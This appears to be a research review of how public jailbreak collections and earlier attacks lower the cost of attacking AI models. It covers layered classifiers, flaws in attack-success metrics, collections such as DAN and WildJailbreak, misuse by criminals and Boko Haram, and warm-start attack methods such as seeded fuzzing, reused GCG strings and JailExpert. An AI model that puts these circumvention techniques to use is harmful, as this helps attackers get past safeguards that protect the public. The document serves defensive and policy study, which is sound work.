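# How public jailbreak collections and earlier attacks change the cost of attacking AI models

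## What is a jailbreak collection, and what does an attacker pay for?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to comply with a request its safeguards should refuse. People have been writing jailbreaks since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and much of their work is public, in research papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) cites a list of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024 and a catalogue of more than 200 attacks. A jailbreak corpus, or collection, is any shared store of such material. An attacker who begins from something that worked before has a warm start, while one with no earlier prompts, code or results has a cold start.

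A public library might have a chatbot that is allowed to discuss any detective novel but must never reveal the ending. The attacker is a reader who wants the endings anyway. How much a collection of old tricks helps this reader depends on how the chatbot refuses and what the reader's effort goes into.

### How a deployed model refuses

Developers build part of the protection into the model itself by training it to decline forbidden requests, including ones that imitate known jailbreaks. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, may have no other protection, and whoever runs a copy can tamper with how it generates text. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies that host their own models can add more layers of protection around them.

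Most of those layers are classifiers, separate programs that sort messages into allowed and forbidden. The library might run one that looks for questions about endings and another that looks for a murderer's name in the reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-step version. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model compares the content with a written policy and blocks high-risk replies. The two larger GPT-5.6 models also have classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it writes. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the reply pauses until another check clears or stops it. On a test set that OpenAI deliberately filled with hard cases, the monitoring caught 94.8% of the biology material it should have caught and 80.6% of the cybersecurity material.

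Stricter classifier settings catch more attacks but also interrupt more legitimate users. Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some harmless requests as a safety margin. When a classifier flags a question, Claude Fable 5 can pass it to a less capable model instead of refusing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut these switches on biology questions by about 85% in the company's tests. The update was mainly meant to help people with ordinary health and school questions.

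Attackers also put their accounts at risk, because OpenAI may review, watch more closely, restrict, suspend or ban an account that trips its monitors too often. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model also refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that look risky.

A jailbreak has to get past all of this at once, and one of OpenAI's tests suggests how much the outer layers add. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With blocking on, it solved 10.0%, and after further fixes it solved none. The zero applies only to that jailbreak, and the UK's AI Security Institute found other working jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round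 of its testing, though it had an inside view of the safeguards that no real attacker would get.

### One ending, or all of them

A reader who tricks the chatbot once learns the ending of one novel. If the same wording works for most novels on the shelf, the reader has a universal jailbreak, meaning a reusable jailbreak that succeeds on most forbidden requests in a domain. The threshold for "most" varies by study. Timm and colleagues require success on at least 75% of the 72 requests they wrote for each domain. OpenAI first asks outside testers to get forbidden output on only several examples, then tries the promising attacks on long tasks.

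Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks than about jailbreaks that get a single answer, because serious misuse takes many steps. OpenAI estimates that a cyberattack needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and reasons that if each needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's cost would rise exponentially. That is right if one blocked message ends the attempt, which requires blocks and bans that last. In that case, a jailbreak that works 95% of the time has a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 messages. If the attacker can try again after a block, the cost grows only in proportion to the number of messages.

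Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks reflects the same concern. A jailbreak scores higher if it takes attackers further beyond what their existing tools can do, works on more tasks, takes less skill to use, or is easier to obtain. A technique that is already public gets the maximum score for availability.

### How researchers measure success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. Researchers collect a set of harmful test requests, apply the attack to each, and send the results to the model. A judge then scores every reply. The judge can be a person or a list of phrases, but it is often another AI model, and a threshold turns its score into a yes or a no. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, write the measure as

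$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} S_i$$

where *m* is the number of requests and *S<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the attack succeeded on request *i* and 0 if it failed. If the reader asks about 50 novels and gets 20 endings, the ASR is 40%.

Two studies that use the ASR formula may be measuring quite different things, partly because it counts requests rather than attempts. If an attack has a chance *p* of working on each independent try, its chance of working at least once in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries, with no improvement in the attack. Some researchers average over all tries. Others count a request as broken if any try succeeds, or if any of several variants of the attack does. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives formulas for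 all three methods.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a published comparison with this flaw. One method had scored 89% and another 31% on the same model, but the first was scored on the best of 392 replies per request and the second on a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply passed the judge. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge.

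The judge matters at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models. Attacks that translated the request into a language with little training data scored 96.0% when the judge checked only that the reply contained no stock refusal phrases. The same attacks scored 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English, which the phrase check counts as a success. The language model was not always the strictest judge. An attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story scored 37.3% with the language model and 0% with a specially trained classifier.

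Even a good judge bends the figures. If an attack truly succeeds on a share α of requests, and each request gets one try, the expected result is

$$\text{measured ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures it wrongly passes. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judges against people's verdicts on 600 replies. The judges wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes. If those error rates held evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to measure 75%, so their counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low.

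The test requests can also be flawed. In the set of 160, Chouldechova and colleagues found questions that break no sensible rule, such as how to do well on adult dating apps. They judged only one of ten requests about political activity to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Timm and colleagues took more care with their 360 requests. For half of them, two outside experts rated whether each request made technical sense and was harmful however politely someone phrased it.

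Researchers also differ in which layers they attack. OpenAI's ASR-like tests of GPT-6 Astra leave out the production classifiers, whereas Timm and colleagues attacked hosted models through the companies' ordinary APIs. The choice of attack can matter more than all the other differences. Fang and colleagues ran 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same judge, and success rates against GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94%. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that even for one attack, a single figure is incomplete without the spread across the attack's settings. An ASR of 60% in one paper and 40% in another may therefore be no evidence that the first attack is better. Comparisons within a study that holds the set-up fixed are much more reliable.

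### What a collection can hold

People use "jailbreak dataset" for several kinds of material, and they are not equally useful to an attacker.

| Material | In the library | Is it a warm start? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | A list of novels with secret endings | No, but it helps with testing |
| Jailbreak prompts | A message that once got one ending | Yes, while the wording still works |
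| Templates | The same message with a blank for the title | Yes, and reusable across novels |
| Attack code | A program that writes such messages | Yes |
| Records of results | A chart of which messages worked on which chatbot | Yes, as a guide to what to try first |

A list of requests is almost no help to an attacker, who already knows what to ask for. AdvBench, the source of the 50 requests that Nguyen and colleagues used, is such a list. It is mainly useful for checking whether an attack works.

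Complete prompts may stop working quickly, even though they look like the most dangerous item in a collection. Timm and colleagues expect public prompts copied word for word to work less well because companies patch the ones that circulate widely. They took most of their 67 techniques from public sources, usually keeping the mechanism but rewriting the text. They call each technique a primitive and combine several into one attack. On this view, an old prompt is most useful as a seed, an example that a person or program uses to develop new versions.

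Prompts and templates are static attacks. The attacker fixes them in advance, and they do not change with the target's replies, even if they include a scripted follow-up question. A dynamic attack queries the target repeatedly and adjusts to its replies. Timm and colleagues left dynamic attacks out of their tests because of the expense, though they consider them especially effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks tend to fail. Code can implement either type. A written description can also be enough to recreate an attack, since Fang and colleagues rebuilt eight of their 30 attacks from the text of the papers alone.

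Records of results can save an attacker a lot of trial and error, even if they contain no attack text, provided they cover the right model. Fang and colleagues tested attacks that present the request as code or a formal specification. These succeeded 65.2% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 2.1% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model also made by OpenAI, so a record from either model would mislead someone attacking the other.

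### What the attacker pays for

The attacker has to find a jailbreak, check that it works reliably, run it for each request, and replace any lost accounts. Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of finding and checking a jailbreak as roughly the price per attempt, times the number of candidates tried before one succeeds, times the number of attempts per candidate.

Their imagined attacker saves messages by dropping weak ideas early. In the library, this reader tries each new wording on 8 novels and drops it if it gets fewer than half the endings. The reader then tries each remaining wording on 95 more novels, because it takes about 103 trials to be reasonably sure that a wording clears the 75% bar. As an invented example, suppose that one in a hundred of the reader's own ideas is universal and one in ten passes the quick screen. Each idea then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 messages on average,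 and finding a universal wording takes about 1,750.

Suppose the attacker instead starts from a collection in which one wording in ten is universal and three in ten survive the screen. Testing each wording takes 8 + 0.3 × 95 = 36.5 messages on average, so finding a universal one takes about 365. The candidates are ten times as likely to be universal, but the number of messages falls only to about a fifth, because more candidates reach the longer test. Starting from a collection reduces the work of finding candidates much more than the work of checking them. Someone else's results may shorten the checks, but a careful attacker will repeat them, since the company may have patched the model in the meantime. Near-copies reduce the saving further. Timm and colleagues correct for them in their formula, reasoning that ten variations on one trick amount to little more than one idea.

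The work needed to get each further ending depends mostly on whether the jailbreak is universal. If it is, each ending takes roughly one message, but if it works for only one novel, the attacker has to search for another jailbreak to get the next ending. Old material reduces this work only if it is reusable.

Lost accounts are the hardest part to price. Menon and Cheng observe that every extra call to the model gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. They propose an adjusted ASR that deducts up to 20% of the credit for a success that needed many calls, which lowers one method's score on the open-weight model Vicuna from 54.0% to 45.3%. But they chose the size of that penalty without measuring how often providers ban accounts. The formula from Timm and colleagues includes the price of messages but not the price of bans. It also assumes the attacker already has their tools,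 so its prices are for a warm start.

An attacker with a warm start sends fewer suspicious messages before finding one that works, which should mean fewer lost accounts. But known jailbreaks may also be easier to detect. Filters can look for known attack patterns, and OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it retests GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. An attacker can instead search on a downloaded model, where there is no account to lose, but the result may not work on the hosted model.

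## What jailbreak material is public, and who uses it?

The first jailbreak collections came from what ordinary users posted online. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts, including 1,405 jailbreaks, from 14 sources between December 2022 and December 2023. Three websites where people post prompts supplied 509 of the jailbreaks, six servers on the chat platform Discord supplied 469, three Reddit forums supplied 425, and two existing datasets supplied the remaining two.

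Shen and colleagues mostly relied on users' own labels to decide what counted as a jailbreak. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and almost always agreed on which were jailbreaks. However, a prompt could enter the collection without ever having worked. The study is named after a famous early jailbreak, usually shortened to DAN, which tells ChatGPT to play a character with no rules.

Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days. The most active account, on Discord, refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4.

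### How long prompts circulated

Shen and colleagues traced how jailbreaks spread by sorting them into 131 groups with similar wording. On average, groups with fewer than nine prompts lasted 42 days, with two accounts posting on two sources. The 11 larger groups lasted an average of 208 days, with 24 accounts posting on seven sources.

These figures measure how long people kept posting a jailbreak, which may be longer or shorter than the time it worked. Shen and colleagues suggest that the larger groups lasted because their prompts were effective, so users kept sharing them and writing variants. That is plausible, but a group with more posts will also tend to have a longer gap between its first and last posts. The data also stop in December 2023, when three of the 11 large groups were still getting new prompts. The original DAN group stopped spreading after October, perhaps because OpenAI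 kept patching against it. The version of ChatGPT released that November resisted most of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tried.

Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites about 23 days later. But from September 2023, the websites carried more than 75% of the jailbreaks posted each month. Some Discord users tried to stop their prompts from spreading because they expected companies to notice anything public. One group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. A count of public jailbreaks will therefore miss some that people are already using.

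One of the websites, JailbreakChat, also kept a rough record of which prompts worked. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), people uploaded prompts, which went online after a brief check, and logged-in users voted on whether each one worked. Users could change their votes at any time, so a prompt's score could fall once it stopped working. The site is now offline, but its prompts survive in at least two research collections, including Shen and colleagues'.

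### Collections built by researchers

Researchers have since built collections mainly to compare attacks and defences, or to train models. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) released a store of attack "artefacts", the prompts that an attack produced and the replies they got. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) released a far larger collection, WildJailbreak. The table lists both alongside the best-known related projects.

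| Collection | Contents | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Anything Now* data | 1,405 jailbreaks as users posted them, plus 13,735 ordinary prompts | Studying what people share |
| JailbreakBench | Jailbreak prompts, replies and results; 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones | Comparing attacks and defences |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, code for attacks and defences, and jailbreak prompts | Automated testing of models |
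| EasyJailbreak | Code for 11 attack methods | Running many attacks in one program |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 pairs of prompts and replies | Safety training |
| Jailbreak Foundry | Code for 30 attacks, rebuilt from papers | Comparing attacks under one set-up |

The collections include material from one another, so adding up their sizes would be misleading. For example, JailbreakBench contains the old JailbreakChat prompts, and 45% of its harmful requests come from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition, while the rest are new. Each harmful request is paired with a harmless one on the same topic, which researchers use to check whether a model refuses harmless requests too often.

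JailbreakBench may be more useful to an attacker than its size suggests, because for each request it records the prompt, the model's reply, whether a judge counted the reply as a success, and how many queries the attack needed. But the results are for models such as Llama 2 and Vicuna, which are now very old. Chao and colleagues note that researchers had been reluctant to publish this kind of material. HarmBench's developers released their jailbreak prompts in February 2024, after they had released their paper. Two months after the first version of JailbreakBench came out, several research groups, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team, were using parts of it.

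To build WildJailbreak, Jiang and colleagues took two public sets of real chat logs and kept 16,854 messages that looked like successful jailbreaks. They read about 200 of these by hand and listed 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 look for those tactics and any new ones in the rest. Merging duplicates left 5,688 tactics. They then had a language model rewrite plain harmful requests, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics for each. In the library example, this would be like going through the chatbot's logs, listing every trick readers had tried, and combining the tricks into new messages about other novels.

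The same procedure yielded 510 distinct tactics from 666 prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection. The chat logs supplied 25 times as many messages, so the lower count doesn't necessarily mean that forum users were less inventive. Both sources averaged more than six tactics per message.

Only about 83,000 of WildJailbreak's 262,000 pairs are harmful requests written as jailbreaks. Around 50,000 are plain harmful requests, another 50,000 are harmless questions that sound harmful, and nearly 79,000 look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful. Jiang and colleagues included the harmless material so that models trained on the data would not learn to refuse everything suspicious. They also tested 2,000 similar machine-written jailbreaks, held back from the training data, on 25 models from 2024 or earlier, and found success rates from 15% to 76%.

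### From a paper to working code

Public code is often hard to use. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run the code behind 31 language-model safety benchmarks, 12 of them about jailbreaks. Two doctoral researchers independently spent up to four hours on each available repository. Only 39% of the benchmarks ran without changes, and 16% had flawless installation guides. Of the non-benchmark papers in the study, 44% had a public repository, compared with 87% of the benchmarks. An attacker may not need to run the code, though, because some repositories displayed successful jailbreak replies with no warning or access control.

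Coding agents now make broken or missing code much less of an obstacle. Jailbreak Foundry, by Fang and colleagues, uses one AI model to turn a jailbreak paper into a plan, a second to write the code and a third to check the code against the plan. If the third model finds a mismatch, the code is sent back for revision. The system then runs the attack under the conditions described in the paper and compares its success rate with the one the paper reports. If the rebuilt attack falls more than ten percentage points short, another coding agent tries once to repair it.

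A conversion took 28.2 minutes on average, with no human programming, and 82% of runs finished within an hour. Fang and colleagues write that when people convert attacks by hand, a new attack typically reaches the shared testing tools weeks or months after publication. However, they chose fairly convenient papers. All 30 attacks use only text, none requires access to the model's internals, and every paper had reported results on one of two standard sets of requests.

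The copies were good but not exact. Their success rates typically differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points in either direction, and the largest gap was 20 points. On average the copies scored only 0.26 points higher, but this understates the gaps because overshoots and undershoots cancel out.

Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code to consult. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. They picked some of the five because the system had done especially well on them, so the usual benefit of having the code may be smaller. Without the code, success rates fell only slightly for simple attacks based on templates, but by nearly 49 percentage points for one complicated attack. Withholding code therefore seems to hinder the rebuilding of complicated attacks more than simple ones,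 because the papers on simple attacks contain nearly all the necessary instructions.

Fang and colleagues also run a public leaderboard where other researchers can submit attacks. They present the system as a measuring tool for authorised testers but acknowledge that it could make misuse easier.

### Where jailbreakers post now

New jailbreaks still tend to come from informal communities. Drawing on earlier research, *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a rough division of labour between platforms. People post early findings on Reddit and test them together on Discord. They share code and successful techniques on GitHub, a software-sharing site, and accounts with large followings on X bring them to a wider audience. Gasmi and colleagues also monitored the four platforms themselves between January and May 2025 and collected 198 items after filtering out a great deal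 of irrelevant discussion.

Many jailbreakers publish their jailbreaks on X instead of reporting them privately because companies' reward programmes would require them to stay silent indefinitely, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). A post on X can reach potential attackers at the same time as the company.

### What criminals do with it

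Reports of AI misuse are often weak evidence about jailbreak collections, because a criminal may not have needed a jailbreak or may have written one without help. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) points out that an ordinary but convincing conversation is often enough to get dangerous answers from a chatbot.

The best evidence on shared jailbreaks comes from criminals' discussions. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched an archive of cybercrime forums and found 97,895 threads that mentioned AI between November 2022 and December 2025. They analysed 3,203 of these closely, then took a further sample that ran to July 2026. Forum members regularly asked for and shared jailbreaks, mostly for ChatGPT and other mainstream models, but Hughes and colleagues found much less evidence that this material helps them commit crimes.

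Much of the early excitement was about "Dark AI", chatbots such as WormGPT that sellers advertised as unrestricted. Many people asked for free access, but few described doing anything useful with the chatbots. The apparent developers of one such product eventually wrote that it was just an unrestricted chatbot built on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model, and that a well-known public jailbreak for ChatGPT would work as well or better. They were complaining about bad publicity, which gave them a motive to play the product down, but more sceptical forum members had already said much the same.

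After late 2024, forum members became frustrated with jailbreaking as they found it increasingly hard to find working methods for the mainstream models. A method usually lasted between a few days and a week. Many members turned to sharing old jailbreaks for open-weight models, which don't change once downloaded, but those models were slower, less capable and demanding to run. Jailbreaking remained a major topic in 2026, with increasingly elaborate methods.

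Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners used jailbroken chatbots to learn hacking or build working tools. Beginners mostly relied on ready-made scripts, as they had before. Skilled members used AI mainly for ordinary programming, which requires no jailbreak.

Successful criminals may keep quiet about their methods. Hughes and colleagues reply that somebody would probably advertise a real breakthrough, because it would bring status and customers. This is reasonable for the forums they studied, where people sell tools and compete for reputation. It is much less convincing for organised crime groups and government hackers, which they did not study.

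The forums also have a busy trade in chatbot accounts and services for getting around bans. This affects the cost of an attack because a cheap replacement account makes a ban less of a deterrent. But many buyers only want to avoid usage limits or pay less for a premium subscription, and by 2026 many offers of Claude access were scams. Buying a resold account is therefore poor evidence that someone used a jailbreak.

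Some sellers offer jailbroken access directly. Hughes and colleagues describe earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who examined 212 such services in 2023 and found that they all ran on eight underlying systems. Lin and colleagues used the services to produce malicious code, phishing emails and fake websites. Their tests show that some of the services worked, but not what paying customers did with them. In another case from 2023, a forum member advertised fake nude images of any woman the buyer chose, for a dollar each. The seller may have used a jailbreak or just a model with poor safeguards.

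Developers publish their own reports of misuse, generally without the underlying data. Hughes and colleagues cite one in which Anthropic says that groups involved in cyber-espionage used its coding assistant to run common hacking tools on a larger scale. They also cite a rebuttal that suggests many of those attempts failed. The case, as they describe it, is evidence of misuse but not of attackers using a shared jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, but do not say whether those jailbreaks came from a public source.

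### What armed and extremist groups do with it

Supporters of extremist groups also exchange prompts. DW reports on a June 2026 analysis by Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats. They found Telegram channels where supporters of groups such as Islamic State discussed how to use AI. Members shared prompts and links to conversations, planned how to get the answers they wanted from chatbots, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Sharing of roughly this kind could give an attacker a head start, although some of the prompts may have been for harmless requests.

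The most detailed account of an armed group's use of AI comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the interviews took place in 2025 and 2026. The interviewees came from both main factions, one of which is aligned with Islamic State. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the tools they used.

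Members of the Islamic State-aligned faction said that foreign operatives visited their camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. One session reportedly included 30 to 50 people. The trainers supplied laptops and explained how to write prompts and jailbreak the models. Both factions then set up specialist units that managed accounts on several platforms and answered commanders' questions. Ordinary fighters generally had no access.

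When a chatbot refused a request, trained members tried to work around it or asked the outside trainers for help. If a company blocked an account, they switched to another. Former members said that AI had helped them make more powerful explosives and coordinate attacks with smaller units. Much of what they asked was less clearly forbidden. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, for example, a former fighter describes using AI to learn how to jump a motorcycle over a trench.

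The interviews are the clearest evidence that a violent group has used jailbreaks it learned from someone else. But they rely on former members' memories, and Juelich did not measure how much the chatbots improved the group's abilities or claim that the chatbots enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Nearly all the use that former members described was in 2023 and 2024, against much older safeguards.

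Neither HSToday nor eNCA reports where the trainers got their jailbreaks. They could have copied them from a public forum, learned them from other armed groups or developed them themselves. If they had their own methods, removing public collections would have made little difference to the training. If they relied on public prompts, they would have needed new ones whenever a company patched the old ones. Members' habit of going back to the trainers after a refusal fits either explanation.

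## How much work does a warm start save?

In published tests, reusing old jailbreak material has cut the work of a new attack by up to 99%, but often by much less. In a few cases it saved nothing or made the attack less successful. The biggest savings came from knowing which piece of old material to try first, and picking one blindly saves much less.

Some researchers measure the saving in queries to the target, some in steps of a search on a downloaded model, and others report only how many more requests succeeded. A tenfold saving in search steps may matter less to an attacker than a twofold saving in queries, because only queries to a hosted model put an account at risk.

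### Starting a search from known prompts

GPTFuzzer, a program from 2023, automates what forum users had been doing by hand. It produces variants of known jailbreaks and keeps the ones that work, starting from 77 templates written by people. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack*, trace these templates to JailbreakChat, the website where users voted on one another's prompts. When they ran GPTFuzzer, its best template worked on 87.3% of 50 test requests against the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but on only 24.0% against Llama 2. They suspect that people had written most of the 77 templates for that version of GPT-3.5. If so, a collection gives the largest head start against the models its contributors were attacking.

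GPTFuzzer can't run without seeds, so its results don't show how much the seeds contributed. Measuring that requires running the same search with and without them. *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts* (Hsu, Su and Chen, 2025) makes this comparison with a program that builds a set of 50 reusable prompts on a downloaded model. The program can also be set to favour readable text, because filters can easily spot gibberish. The seeded runs began with copies of one template from AutoDAN, an earlier attack that comes with hand-written prompts. The table gives the share of test requests on which at least one of ten tries succeeded, as judged by a safety classifier.

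| Readability rule | Llama 2, no seed | Llama 2, seeded | Llama 3, no seed | Llama 3, seeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 25.0% | 33.7% | 17.3% | 56.7% |
| Middle | 20.2% | 32.7% | 3.8% | 40.4% |
| Strictest | 15.4% | 23.1% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The seed helped in all six comparisons, and under the strictest readability rule it turned a useless attack on Llama 3 into one that worked about half the time. But with no readability rule, the unseeded program reached 39.4% on Llama 3 and 47.1% on Llama 2, higher than any seeded Llama 2 run in the table. A template written by a person is already readable, so the search no longer has to find wording that is both readable and effective. So the seed helped most where a filter would have caught gibberish. Hsu and colleagues measured success rates but not the number of queries, so their results don't show how much searching the seed saved.

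They also wrote their own seeds, then started three attack programs, including GPTFuzzer, from three different sets of seed templates. All three programs tended to do better with the new seeds than with the older public ones. But prompts that the program developed on Llama 2 from the new seeds worked on only 5.8% of requests to GPT-4 within ten tries, compared with 48.1% for prompts developed from the AutoDAN seeds. An attacker who chose seeds by their results on Llama 2 would have picked the less effective set for GPT-4.

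Xiao and colleagues tested another kind of seed in a program where one language model writes attack templates for use on another. The seeds are examples in the writer's instructions. Without examples, only GPT-4 could write templates in the required format, and its best template worked on 34.0% of requests to both Llama 2 and ChatGPT. With good examples and the same number of attempts, Vicuna, a much weaker model, reached 70.0% on Llama 2 and 66.7% on ChatGPT. The examples may not explain the whole difference, because the writer also changed, and Vicuna's weaker safeguards may have made it less likely to refuse to write jailbreaks. Still, the examples allowed a small free model to write templates that it could not otherwise have produced in the required format.

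The same experiments give a rough idea of how many queries good examples save. The program tests each new template on 50 requests, so a round of 50 templates takes 2,500 queries. One set of examples reached 70.0% on Llama 2 in a single round, while a weaker set reached 57.3% after three rounds, or 7,500 queries, though that result varied widely between repeats.

### Reusing a solution from one request for the next

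A reader who has found a wording that gets a model to reveal one novel's ending can use it as a starting point for the next novel. In *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps and tried to explain why. They worked mainly with GCG, a 2023 attack that adds a short string to a request and changes the string step by step. Each step uses calculations from inside the model to estimate which changes would make a compliant answer more likely, so the attacker needs a model that can be downloaded.

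A cold start begins such a search from a string of meaningless filler, while a warm start begins from a string taken from an earlier search on another request. LeVi and colleagues prepared 25 warm-start strings, then ran GCG on 50 new requests to Llama 2 7B, with a limit of 500 steps per request.

| Starting string | Requests that succeeded | Median steps in successful searches | Mean steps in successful searches |
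|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 50% | 185 | 212 |
| One of the 25, picked at random | 78% | 122 | 141 |
| The best match among the 25 | 100% | 2 | 23 |
| A single string made to suit many requests | 58% | 197 | 188 |

Starting from a random one of 25 stored strings cut the median search by about a third, while selecting the most promising one for each request cut it by 99%. The program tries each string once on the new request and starts from the one that brings the model closest to a compliant answer. This check takes little computing and predicts the length of the search fairly well. When LeVi and colleagues compared 18 starting strings for each request, the typical rank correlation between the first check and the number of steps was 0.74 on Llama 2 and 0.46 on Vicuna, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order.

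Their explanation concerns the model's internal activity. In each layer, that activity is a long list of numbers, which mathematicians can treat as a point in space. The change that a jailbreak makes is then a direction:

$$\Delta a = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\bar{a}^{\,l}_{\text{jailbreak}} - \bar{a}^{\,l}_{\text{plain}}\right)$$

Here *L* is the number of layers, and the two terms in brackets are the average activity in layer *l* with and without the jailbreak. Earlier researchers had subtracted activity on harmful and harmless prompts in the same way to find a direction associated with refusal. LeVi and colleagues found that as GCG works on different requests, its strings push the activity in increasingly similar directions and further from refusal. They call this shared direction a compliance direction. An old string already pushes the activity partway in that direction, so a search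 that starts from it has less left to change.

The evidence for this account is mostly correlational, but the account fits the otherwise odd result that only 44% of the 25 stored strings had originally succeeded on Llama 2. A failed attempt can evidently still be a good starting point, so a collection limited to successful jailbreaks leaves out useful material.

Some features of the experiment make the saving look larger. GCG normally considers 512 possible changes at each step, but LeVi and colleagues allowed only 16, partly to bring out the effect of the starting string. When they allowed 64, randomly reused strings performed closer to chosen ones. The cold start also did much better on requests from AdvBench, succeeding 90% of the time with a median of 64 steps, though the chosen strings still needed a median of only one.

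LeVi and colleagues also counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, a lenient check that Nguyen and colleagues found misleading. When they rechecked the replies using GPT-4 as the judge, the same starting method still performed best.

Old solutions are less useful for a different type of attack. On a small DeepSeek model, an attack that alters the model's numerical input directly needed a median of 20 steps from a cold start, 10 when it started from a string found by the same attack, and 14.5 when it started from a GCG string. The GCG string therefore saved about half as many steps.

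### Keeping records of past attacks

An attacker can store past prompts along with their results. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants*, built a program called JailExpert that does this. Each record holds a request, the finished jailbreak, the template and rewriting method behind it, and a running count of successes and failures. JailExpert sorts similar records into groups. For a new request, it ranks the groups by estimated fit, tries them in that order and updates the counts. The approach comes from case-based reasoning, an old branch of AI in which a program solves a problem by looking up similar ones.

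Wang and colleagues filled the store by running four existing attack methods on JailbreakBench's requests against seven models, including Llama 2, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. This produced 1,658 records of successful attacks. They then tested JailExpert on the same seven models with 110 other requests.

On average, JailExpert succeeded on 90% of the requests. The most successful rival was AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that also builds up a list of strategies as it runs, with 73%. To compare efficiency, Wang and colleagues divide the success rate by the number of queries, including those spent on failures:

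$$\text{success per query} = \frac{\text{ASR in percent}}{\text{average queries per request}}$$

The paper reports that JailExpert was about 2.7 times as efficient as its most efficient rival, ReNeLLM, with a score of 20.2 against 7.4. No single rival achieved both a 73% success rate and an efficiency score of 7.4. AutoDAN-Turbo reached 73% but scored only 4.4 for efficiency, and ReNeLLM succeeded on only 66% of requests.

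The 2.7 reflects both fewer queries and a higher success rate. Rearranging the formula gives about 90 ÷ 20.2 = 4.5 queries per request for JailExpert and 66 ÷ 7.4 = 8.9 for ReNeLLM, so JailExpert needed about half as many queries. The advantage varied greatly between models. JailExpert was six times as efficient as ReNeLLM on Llama 2 13B, but the two were almost level on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with scores of 31.6 and 30.5.

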